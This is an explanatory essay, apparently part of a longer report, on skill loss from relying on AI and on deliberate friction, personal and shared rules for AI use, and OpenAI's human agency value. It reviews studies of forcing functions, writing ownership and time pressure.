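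In medicine, there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", according to Mori, whom Lenharo quotes. Lenharo also cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. Pedersen and colleagues would give the AI mainly to trainees and early-career doctors, because it helped them but did little for experienced doctors.

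That proposal raises the worry about never-skilling, since trainees have the most left to learn. The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring, but every doctor in it had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. It supports giving AI to people who have learned the basics without it, but it didn't test people who start with AI on their first day. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in doctors, the Polish one, so any rule about this is largely guesswork for now.

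### How much practice is enough

How often people need to practise differs from skill to skill, and nobody has measured it for most of the skills that people now hand to AI. Resuscitation is one of the few skills for which researchers have compared schedules. In a 2019 trial by Anderson and colleagues, people practised chest compressions and rescue breaths on a dummy every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the yearly group. Most of the benefit came from practising every month instead of every three months, but many workplaces run courses only every year or two.

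Official minimums are a poorer guide. To carry passengers, a US pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days. This ensures that pilots have recently handled an aircraft, but Casner's pilots could do that. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, and a pilot can make three landings in clear weather at a familiar airport without doing much of either.

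Without better evidence, a person can use test results to decide how often to practise. A programmer who has decided to keep the ability to find faults could repair one without AI every month and note how long it takes. If his times hold steady for half a year, he can switch to every two months. If they get worse, he should practise more often, or admit that he doesn't need the skill himself and arrange for someone else to have it.

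## Deliberate friction

Deliberate friction is effort, delay or interruption that a designer adds to a tool so that the user thinks or takes part. For example, a programmer may resolve to attempt every difficult function himself before asking his AI assistant, but still ask it first on most days because the answer is only seconds away. A tool can help him keep his resolution by making the answer slightly harder to get.

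Badly designed tools also take effort to use. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an essay in favour of friction, distinguishes bad design from useful friction by what the effort goes into. A cluttered screen uses up attention that the user needs for the task, while useful friction directs attention to the task. While building prototypes for *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tried chatbot replies with random capital letters, shaking text, and symbols in place of some nouns. They dropped all three because users would have spent their effort deciphering the reply.

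Friction is also different from refusal. An assistant that refuses to help with an essay leaves the student to write it alone or find another assistant. One that uses friction might ask for her main argument first, then help once she gives it.

### What each kind is meant to restore

Each kind of friction tries to bring back a mental step that an instant, finished answer lets people skip.

| Kind of friction | Example | Step it is meant to restore |
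|---|---|---|
| Answering first | The user enters an answer before seeing the AI's | Forming a judgment of one's own |
| Delay | The AI's answer appears after 30 seconds | Making a guess while there is nothing to copy |
| Hints or unfinished output | The AI gives one sentence, or asks a question | Completing the reasoning |
| Prompts to question an answer | The tool asks what the AI has assumed | Looking for reasons why the answer may be wrong |
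| Reminders to stop | A message appears after an hour of use | Deciding whether to continue |

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that answering a question before seeing an AI's answer is a defence against anchoring. People who see the AI's answer first tend to stay close to it. Someone who has written down 40 before seeing the AI answer 60 has a disagreement to resolve.

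A cognitive forcing function is friction that makes the user reason before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that fits. Requiring users to give their own answer before they see the AI's is a clear example. A delay works this way only if users spend the time thinking, and nothing makes them do so.

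Reminders to stop are instead meant to make people consider whether to use the tool at all. Most of the evidence for them comes from social media. Chen and Gero summarise studies in which reminders, time limits and similar obstacles reduced mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. Some laws now require chatbots to give such reminders.

### Desirable difficulties

Supporters of friction often appeal to "desirable difficulties", a term the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced in the 1990s for difficulties that make practice harder but its results more lasting. Examples include spreading practice over several days and testing oneself instead of rereading.

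In an experiment Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, students read a short passage and then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled more of it, 81% against 75%. After a week, those who had tested themselves recalled more, 56% against 42%.

A desirable difficulty looks like a mistake at first, so someone who judges a study method by how well it is going today will choose an easier one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes research on teaching in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but learned more from demanding ones. Users' complaints about friction are therefore weak evidence that it isn't helping them learn.

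The theory does not support adding friction for people who do not want to learn. It also applies only to difficulties that exercise the ability being learned. Having to hold down four keys to read a formula, for example, does not strengthen memory of it the way having to recall it does. Most experiments on friction in AI tools measure performance on the same task on the same day, so they do not test whether the difficulty was desirable in Bjork's sense.

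### Catching wrong answers

Buçinca and colleagues applied cognitive forcing functions from medicine to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the pictures. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

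Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. The rest had one of three forcing functions. They had to choose first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it. Results did not differ reliably among these three, so the table combines them.

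| Ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people without AI still did much better on the same pictures, so forcing functions undid less than half of the harm the AI's mistakes had caused.

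Forcing functions also made no real difference to the total score. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the pictures, so an improvement of 19 points on those should have raised the total by nearly five points, but it rose by one. This implies that when the AI was right, people with forcing functions chose correctly about 67% of the time, against 72% for those who saw the explanation immediately. People who had thought for themselves seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice.

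Participants found the system more complex when it included friction. Across all the designs, those who most liked and trusted the version they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that keeps whichever version its customers rate highest could easily remove the friction that protects them.

A long document takes more time to check than a picture of a meal. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that make people question an AI's answer. In their study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing customers' reviews of an app. The researchers planted an error in each of three plans, and it carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group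 only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the error.

The people asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. However, the difference between this group and the control group, which had no prompt, was not statistically significant. The assumptions prompt was reliably better only than the what-if prompt, whose users accepted more flawed drafts than the control group did.

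In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. But in the same analysis people did better on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. The outcome may therefore have been coded backwards, in which case the assumptions prompt did help. Until this is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence either way. Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination did not reliably improve their feedback.

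Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a study in which forcing functions failed more clearly. With 373 participants, nearly twice as many as the meal study, it found that three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A possible explanation is that forcing functions can only restore a judgment the person is able to make. In the meal study, half the people without AI could spot the right ingredient in the pictures the AI got wrong. Predicting violence is difficult even for specialists, so a person's first guess gives them little reason to overrule the AI.

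Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested friction against manipulation. In their experiment with a scripted chatbot, a second program monitored some participants' conversations. When it only warned them as soon as it detected manipulation, they followed 53.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards, compared with 71.7% for people with no help. When it also made them write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from having no help. Each group had only 30 people, so the written reply could still have a modest benefit, but there was no sign of one in this experiment.

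The extra demand may have got in the way. In a brain-imaging study, people disregarded more warnings when the warnings interrupted another task than when they came at a quieter moment. People also stop noticing warnings they see often. Changing a warning's appearance slows this down, but if friction appears at every step, people are likely to start responding out of habit, as they do when they click to accept a website's cookies.

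Hints have a mixed record too. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who saw part of an AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. A partial solution can leave out the mistake a person is trying to find. Hints make more sense for learning. In Liu and colleagues' trial, people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who had worked alone.

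### Keeping a part in the writing

When people write with an AI, friction is meant to keep the text their own, as there may be no wrong answer to catch. Chen and Gero had 24 people each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with each of six kinds of friction, then rated how strongly they felt that the text was their own.

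| Design | What the user had to do | Ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words and get back about half as many | 3.92 |
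| Elenchus | Answer the chatbot's questions, with no answers in return | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | Write everything | 4.71 |

All six increased people's sense of ownership, and most helped them remember what they had written. When tested at the end of the session, participants recalled 38% of the paragraph they wrote with the ordinary chatbot, 78% of the one they wrote with Elenchus, and 88% of the one they wrote alone.

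Writing alone took less time than any of the six designs, produced the strongest sense of ownership, and was less work than many of them. For a paragraph this short, someone who wanted those benefits would have done better without the chatbot. Friction is only worth adding if the remaining help justifies the effort, and the study did not measure the quality of the paragraphs. The help might justify the effort for a long report or an unfamiliar subject.

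Participants were frustrated for different reasons. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another thought the timer's only purpose was to frustrate the user. Elenchus annoyed a participant who had already decided what to argue and wanted facts to support it. User Echo caused the least frustration. When interviewees were asked which design gave the greatest sense of ownership, it was the second most popular answer, but it was one of the weakest designs in the ratings and did not improve recall.

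Some participants found ways around the friction. To reach the 20-word minimum, one padded requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Friction also changed how people worked in ways the designers might have hoped for. When limited to one sentence at a time, the participant who had padded requests asked in turn for a thesis, a first claim, an explanation of it, evidence and examples, and so had to plan the paragraph.

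A word count is easy to game because it measures effort rather than thought. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to measure thought with an "engage-to-unlock" design. The assistant first guides the user with questions and hints. It offers to write text only when another AI model judges that the user's draft contains a position and at least one argument for it.

In one experiment, 398 people wrote an essay on the four-day working week from four research summaries. They then checked eight AI-written passages about the same research, half of them flawed, without AI help. Some wrote the essay without an assistant, and some had an ordinary chatbot from the start. An engage-to-unlock group began with an assistant that guided them and unlocked its writing feature based on what they had written. To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting, another group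 had the same assistant, but the writing feature unlocked after the same number of minutes as it had for someone in the engage-to-unlock group, regardless of what they had written.

| | Minutes writing | Minutes checking | Messages to the AI | Share of essay copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 3.4 | 47% |
| Unlocked by the user's draft | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.7 | 27% |
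| Unlocked by the clock | 27.6 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 25% |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, engage-to-unlock made people spend about five minutes longer on the essay and five minutes less on checking. They reported more effort but not more frustration, and they checked about as accurately. Most kept asking for guidance even when they no longer had to. Of the 98 people who unlocked the writing feature, only 46 used it.

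Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked out their own position could judge the passages faster. If so, the people who wrote the whole essay themselves should have been fast too, but they took 21 minutes, almost as long as those with the ordinary chatbot. The people with the guiding assistant may have been faster for another reason, perhaps because it gave them practice in questioning the evidence.

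The comparison with the clock is also weaker than the researchers intended. They recruited that group separately instead of assigning people at random, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its 94 members from ever getting the writing feature. Both groups copied about the same amount from the AI, so on that measure it made no clear difference whether the restriction ended because of the user's thinking or the clock.

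Unlike Chen and Gero, they found no reliable difference in how comfortable people would be publishing the essay under their own name. Participants in Chen and Gero's smaller study tried every design and could compare them, while these participants each tried only one. In ordinary life, people seldom write the same thing twice with two versions of a tool, so they may not notice the difference in ownership that Chen and Gero found.

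### When time is short

The best moment to bring in an AI depends on how much time a person has for the task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits, and participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

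Half the participants had ten minutes and half had thirty. They could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust.

| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
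| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot early or throughout did clearly better than those who were made to wait for it. Of those who waited, 38% said they couldn't make good use of the chatbot in the roughly three minutes they had left. With thirty minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed reliably in their scores. The evidence that early access does harm when there is plenty of time is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps when time is short.

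Starting alone had another benefit for people who had thirty minutes. Those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. The other groups did not get this benefit from the AI or from their own thinking. Eight of the people who got the chatbot late had first written only arguments against the offer, then added some in favour once they had the chatbot. One had asked it for the pros and cons after reaching a decision.

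Participants in all the groups rated their own critical thinking about equally, so they could not have told from experience which arrangement suited them. Su and colleagues also cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which writers who brainstormed alone before using an AI had more original ideas.

Requiring everyone to always try a task themselves before asking AI for help would be bad for someone with a deadline in ten minutes. A programmer who wants to keep his skills can turn this friction on for an afternoon's work and off when a customer's system is down.

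### People who enjoy thinking and people who do not

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing functions would mostly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", so they measured it. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. In the easier part of the task, choosing what to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount. The psychiatric study also found that forcing functions helped people low in need for cognition least.

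In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use an AI to think up products for students. One version of the AI hid every second word of its output, one revealed the words gradually, and one described its idea only as a metaphor. A designer who was given the metaphor of a labyrinth thought of a maze and then of a game. Another said of the metaphors, "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it", and found this liberating.

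Two of the six participants rejected nearly all of the friction. One of them, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction, said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on". Kocaballi and colleagues point out that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. Six people are too few to establish this, and the metaphors always came last, when participants were tired. But if it is true, many of the people who need friction will refuse it when it is optional, and making it mandatory will be hardest on those who benefit least.

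### When the AI is nearly always right

The AI that gave meal advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Current assistants are much more accurate on many tasks, and friction meant to catch errors becomes harder to justify as errors become rarer.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *d* the amount by which friction lowers the chance that a person follows a wrong answer. On average, it prevents one such mistake in every

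1 / ((1 − *a*) × *d*)

answers. For the meals, *d* was 64% − 48%, or 0.16. Suppose a 30-second delay always works this well.

| Accuracy of the AI | Answers per mistake prevented | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 12.5 minutes |
| 90% | about 63 | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 625 | 5.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 6,250 | 52 hours |

Five hours of waiting is reasonable to prevent a fatal overdose, but not to prevent a dull restaurant choice. *d* may also change, because people who almost never find a mistake may stop looking for one during the delay. Preventing each mistake would then take more than five hours of waiting.

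As in the example of the 100 questions, people who think for themselves also reject some good advice. At the rates implied by the meal experiment, forcing functions would raise the total score only if the AI were less than about 79% accurate. With a 99%-accurate AI, they would lower the score by nearly five points. The threshold is approximate because it depends on small differences between rounded figures, and nobody has run the experiment with an AI that is nearly always right.

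Designers can add friction only where errors are likely or hard to undo. A coding agent could work without interruption until it is about to delete a database, then ask the programmer to type what will be lost. If this happens twice a year, the programmer is unlikely to answer out of habit. But the agent has to identify which steps are risky, and it may get that wrong too.

Friction that helps people learn, or work out what they think before they hear another view, is useful even when the AI makes no mistakes. A student who copies a perfect proof learns no more than one who copies a flawed proof, and perhaps less, because she never has to find out what went wrong. As AI improves, the best reasons for friction will increasingly concern its effect on the user rather than the quality of the answer.

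### The paternalism objection

If the purpose of friction is to improve the user, she can reasonably ask who decided that she needed improving. The objection runs as follows:

1. Competent adults are entitled to decide how much effort to put into matters that mainly affect themselves.
2. Friction that a user cannot switch off makes her put in effort that she would rather avoid.
3. The designer adds this friction for her own good.
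4. It is wrong to override a competent adult's choice in such matters for her own good.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to impose friction on competent adults in matters that mainly affect themselves.

The conclusion applies most directly to assistants that adults use for their own letters, holidays and hobbies. It does not cover children, or a programmer whose code will run in a hospital, because the friction in that case protects patients.

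Defenders of friction sometimes reply that no design is neutral. An assistant that gives complete answers instantly also shapes how people think, and a company chose to build it that way. This is true, and it is a reason for companies to think about which design to make the default, but not a reason to withhold the other one.

The second premise can also be disputed, because a user who wants to avoid the effort now may be glad of it later, like someone who asks a friend to keep them to a diet. Some users do feel this way. The programmer in Yang's study was pleased when his assistant held him to his own rule, but he had asked for it. A designer who assumes that everybody secretly wants such a rule is guessing, and a user may still want quick answers after thinking it over.

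The fourth premise is the most disputed. Many people accept seat belt laws because the interference is small and the benefit is large. A half-minute delay is also a small interference, but defending it this way requires evidence of a large benefit, which the experiments do not provide. Forcing functions left the total score for the meals unchanged, failed with psychiatric risk, and helped some people much less than others. Even if one rejects the fourth premise, the case for imposing friction on adults for their own good is weak for now.

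Friction can also mislead people. During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, when in fact the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a product that did the same would be deceiving its users to make them think for themselves. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend telling people why the friction is there, for example that they are seeing fragments to help them build ideas rather than copy them.

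### Chosen, default and imposed friction

Friction that users choose for themselves avoids the paternalism objection entirely. It also fits the purpose best, because users know which abilities they want to keep and an assistant would have to guess. Its weakness is that users can turn it off when it matters. A programmer who wants to try problems before getting help will be most tempted to turn it off when a problem is hard, which is also when trying would teach him most. Delaying the change until the next morning would help him and still leave the decision to him.

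Friction that is on by default reaches people who have never considered whether they want it. Anyone who objects can turn it off with a click, so it does not override anyone's choice for long. But it slows everyone down a little, including people who only want a quick answer, and people in a hurry may not find the switch. A company that tried it could ask people after a month whether they wanted to keep it. If nearly everyone had switched it off, that would not prove it useless, since people also avoid difficulties that help them learn, but the company would need evidence that it helps before bringing it back.

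Imposed friction is easiest to defend when an institution already has the authority to set the rules and people other than the user bear the risk, or when the users are children. The high school in Turkey that gave some classes a tutor with hints instead of answers did not ask each student's permission, just as it does not ask before assigning homework. Even in these cases, friction in one tool works only if users cannot switch to another. A student with a phone can get the answer from a different assistant, and Kocaballi and colleagues warn that people abandon tools whose friction they cannot avoid.

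None of these experiments compared the three arrangements, so we don't know how many people would choose friction or whether it works better for those who do. Even when friction is imposed, people may need a way to skip it when time is short. A hospital might require its pharmacists to enter a dose before they see the AI's, but a pharmacist with a patient in cardiac arrest needs to get past that screen immediately. The hospital can let her skip the step, record that she did, and ask her about it the next day.

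## Rules of use for people and for assistants

Designers can build friction into a single tool, but people can also set themselves rules that apply to every tool they use. A student might write her own first draft before opening an assistant. A programmer might keep Friday mornings free of AI, or explain each function in his own words before he shares it. Someone else might take an assistant's advice on anything except his family.

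The alternative is to decide each time. Breunig (2026) describes this as a heavy user of AI in *Using AI Without Losing Your Humanity*. Breunig found it acceptable that years of typing had worsened their handwriting, but slightly less acceptable that they had learned the streets less well since getting a phone with maps. With AI, Breunig sometimes hesitates over whether they are willing to forget how to do a task, then thinks that maybe it is okay "just this once".

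### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard example of precommitment, which means restricting one's later choices because one expects to choose badly.

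The economist Thomas Schelling collected more ordinary methods in essays from the late 1970s and 1980s. People give a friend their car keys before they start drinking, order lunch before they are hungry, or put the alarm clock where they can't reach it from bed.

Suppose a programmer would take 20 minutes longer to write a function himself than to ask an AI assistant, but the practice would save him 30 minutes later. Like many people, he gives anything in the future only half its weight. When he plans next month's work, both the extra time and the time saved are in the future, so he compares 10 minutes with 15 and intends to write the function himself. When he has to write it, the extra 20 minutes are immediate, so he compares 20 with 15 and asks the assistant.

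If *c* is the cost of practising, *b* the later benefit and *β* the weight he gives to the future, he plans to practise when *b* is greater than *c*, but does it only when *βb* is greater than *c*. A rule helps him when

*βb* < *c* < *b*.

Someone without this bias can also have trouble deciding case by case. Writing one function himself gives the programmer so little practice that he may leave that benefit out of the comparison. After two hundred functions, he could have lost the skill even though no single decision looked like a mistake. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that a personal rule works by changing what is at stake. If the programmer breaks his rule today, he has reason to expect that he will break it tomorrow, so he now stands to lose more than one function's worth of practice.

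Schelling recommended rules that draw clear lines rather than limits on quantity. "No AI before noon" is easier to keep than "less AI" because it leaves no room to argue about whether the rule has been broken. He also suggested requiring notice before a relapse, so that a person who wants to drop a rule has to wait.

Clear rules are often wrong in particular cases. A student whose rule is to write a draft before asking an assistant for help has to draft even a complaint to the gas company. She could limit the rule to writing that expresses her own opinion, but then she has to decide what counts, and when she is tired she may decide that an essay on tax policy doesn't.

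A rule can also become a ritual that a person follows without getting its intended benefit. The student types two careless lines, calls them a draft, and asks the assistant for the essay. The programmer reads out the assistant's comments on a function instead of explaining it. Other rules become rituals because circumstances change. Checking every total by hand made sense when chatbots often got sums wrong, but a person may continue out of habit after the checks stop finding errors.

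One protection is to write down what the rule is for and when to review it. If the programmer wants to stay good at finding faults, he can occasionally test himself without AI to see whether the Friday mornings are helping. Some rituals don't need this kind of justification. A family that keeps phones away from the dinner table may simply like dinner better that way.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

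Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) tested precommitment with executives taking a course at MIT. One class had evenly spaced deadlines for three papers, while students in the other chose their own and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. Most of those who could choose set deadlines earlier than they had to, which suggests they knew they might put the work off. But the class that chose its own deadlines got lower grades on average. People may see that they need to commit themselves in advance and still not set strict enough limits. In a later field experiment by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020), students who set their own deadlines were no more likely to finish.

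The closest evidence for limiting time with AI comes from phone use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants an app that let them set daily limits on their own screen time. Over 12 weeks, this reduced their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. But many people already think they spend too long on social media, whereas someone who finds an assistant useful may not set a limit.

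The rules that people recommend for AI have uneven support:

| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Try or draft first | Experiments with AI, with mixed results |
| Explain a result before using it | Studies of learning without AI, and a few people in one experiment with it |
| Keep some hours free of AI | Studies of limits on other apps |
| Keep some decisions free of AI | Mostly argument and advice |

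Drafting first has the most direct evidence, including the experiment with a fictional city council, which also suggests making an exception for urgent work.

Explaining a result may help in a different way, by exposing what a person doesn't know. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, lower after trying to explain how they worked. Explaining can also improve understanding. In a small study by Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994), 14 eighth-grade students who explained each line of a text on the circulation of the blood learned more than ten who read it twice. The closest evidence involving AI is weak because it comes from only two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, who questioned the assistant's code and did well on the quiz.

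In nearly all of these studies, an experimenter decided what people had to do, but a person following a private rule can drop it at any time without telling anyone. A rule may fail even with an experimenter, as it did when people in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI after being told not to.

### When everybody else uses it

Some private rules fail because people lose too much by keeping them. Suppose two students, Ines and Tom, take a course that gives a prize for the better essay. Writing an essay without AI builds a skill worth 3 to each of them, while using AI saves time worth 1. If only one uses AI, that student's essay will look better, which is a gain of 4 for that student and a loss of 4 for the other. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage.

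The first number in each cell is the result for Ines, and the second is the result for Tom.

| | Tom writes alone | Tom uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines writes alone** | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| **Ines uses AI** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

If Tom writes alone, Ines gets 5 by using AI and 3 by not using it. If Tom uses AI, she gets 1 by using it and −1 by not using it. She does better with AI whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So they both use it and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had written alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

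In general, let *k* be the value of the skill, *s* the value of the time saved, and *r* the value of the advantage over someone who doesn't use AI. The students are in this trap when

*s* < *k* < *s* + *r*.

A shared rule is useful when the skill is worth between 1 and 5, where people want to keep it but won't accept every disadvantage of doing so. If it were worth more than 5, Ines would write alone even if Tom used AI, so a private rule would be enough. If it were worth less than 1, both would be better off using AI, and a rule against it would waste their time.

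Ines and Tom each gain 2 by switching to AI, so a promise not to use it would work if breaking it felt worse than losing 2. A teacher could also punish its use. If the teacher catches one case in four, the penalty must exceed 8 to deter them. Punishing fairly is hard because teachers often can't tell who used AI, and some of the students they accuse will be innocent. The same uncertainty makes a promise fragile, since Tom can't see whether Ines kept it.

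The teacher could instead award the prize for an exam that students sit without AI. Using AI for the essays would then give no advantage in winning the prize, so Ines would compare the 3 she gets from writing alone with the 1 she gets from saving time. She could follow her private rule without hurting her chances, whatever Tom did.

Some American parents deal with a similar problem by signing the Wait Until 8th pledge, in which they agree not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. Students could make a similar promise about AI, though a paragraph written by a chatbot is harder to notice than a classmate's phone.

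The table assumes that Ines and Tom value the skill equally. If Tom plans never to write another essay after this course, the skill is worth nothing to him. He then gets 0 when both write alone and 1 when both use AI, so a rule that helps Ines by requiring both to write alone makes him worse off.

### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, make decisions about technology together. Each church district, often 20 to 40 families living near one another, has its own rules, which its members review twice a year before communion. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill explains that the Amish care more about how a device affects family and community life than about whether it is modern.

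Most Amish districts let members ride in other people's cars but not own them, since ownership would make it easier to live far apart. Many keep telephones out of the home and put a shared one in a small hut nearby, so that a farmer can call the vet but calls don't interrupt meals. Kevin Kelly, who visited Amish communities for *What Technology Wants* (2010), describes bishops letting someone try a new device while the neighbours watch how it affects his family. The bishops can tell him to give it up if they don't like the effect.

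This partly solves Ines and Tom's problem. A farmer who gives up a machine doesn't fall behind his neighbours, because they have given it up too. He may still fall behind farmers outside the community, and this economic pressure is one reason the rules change. A firm that limited its programmers' use of AI would face the same pressure from its competitors.

The arrangement can be very hard on dissenters. A baptised member who breaks the rules and won't repent may be expelled, and relatives may then refuse to eat at the same table or do business with them. Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, so adults who want to leave the community have few qualifications for life outside it. Only men serve as ministers, which gives women less say in how a district is run. Disagreements over farm machinery also contributed to a split in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, in 1966.

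A school or a team of programmers could copy the trial and the regular review without the shunning. Every few months, members could discuss what they could no longer do, and change the rules if nobody missed those abilities. The harder decision is whether to let people opt out. If Tom can opt out and still compete for the same prize, Ines has the same problem as before, but if he can't, he has to practise a skill he doesn't want. A separate prize or course would burden both of them less.

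### Rules from a university, a court and an employer

In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into two kinds. Teachers can forbid AI in "secure" assessments, such as supervised exams, while students can use it in "open" ones, such as most work done at home. The university avoids a ban it can't enforce, and students who practise without AI at home get some benefit from it in the exams. Teachers can learn less than they used to from a home essay about what a student can do unaided, so they need enough supervised work to find out.

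In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers in two cases had cited decisions that did not exist. In one of them, a claim for about £90 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases were invented. Lawyers can't skip the check whenever they trust the assistant, because overreliance can also harm their clients and the courts. The rule works only if lawyers can still read a case and judge whether it supports their argument.

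Employers can also push people towards AI. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation. Teams that wanted more staff first had to show why they couldn't do the work with AI, and questions about AI use became part of performance reviews. In the payoff table, this lowers the payoff for abstaining. A programmer there who kept his Friday mornings free of AI might have to explain why, which would be easier if the company had set aside the time for everyone.

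### OpenAI's human agency value

Companies also write rules for how assistants should treat the people who rely on them. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave. The version of October 29, 2026 is organised around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

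Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines facilitating human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers the February 2025 version, already included a similar goal, that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". The new version turns this goal into more specific guidance.

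According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares OpenAI's revised Model Spec with the previous version, a model should briefly explain the trade-off when a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to build. It should then let the user choose between having the work done and doing it together, without giving an unwanted lecture. Where it fits the user's goals, the model should also encourage contact with other people and avoid replacing it.

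If a programmer tells GPT that he is learning Python and then asks for a finished script, GPT should mention that writing it himself would be good practice and ask which he prefers. If he has never mentioned wanting to learn, GPT should normally just write the script. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would also write the script in the second case, though it could act on a reasonable inference that relying on it is bad for the user.

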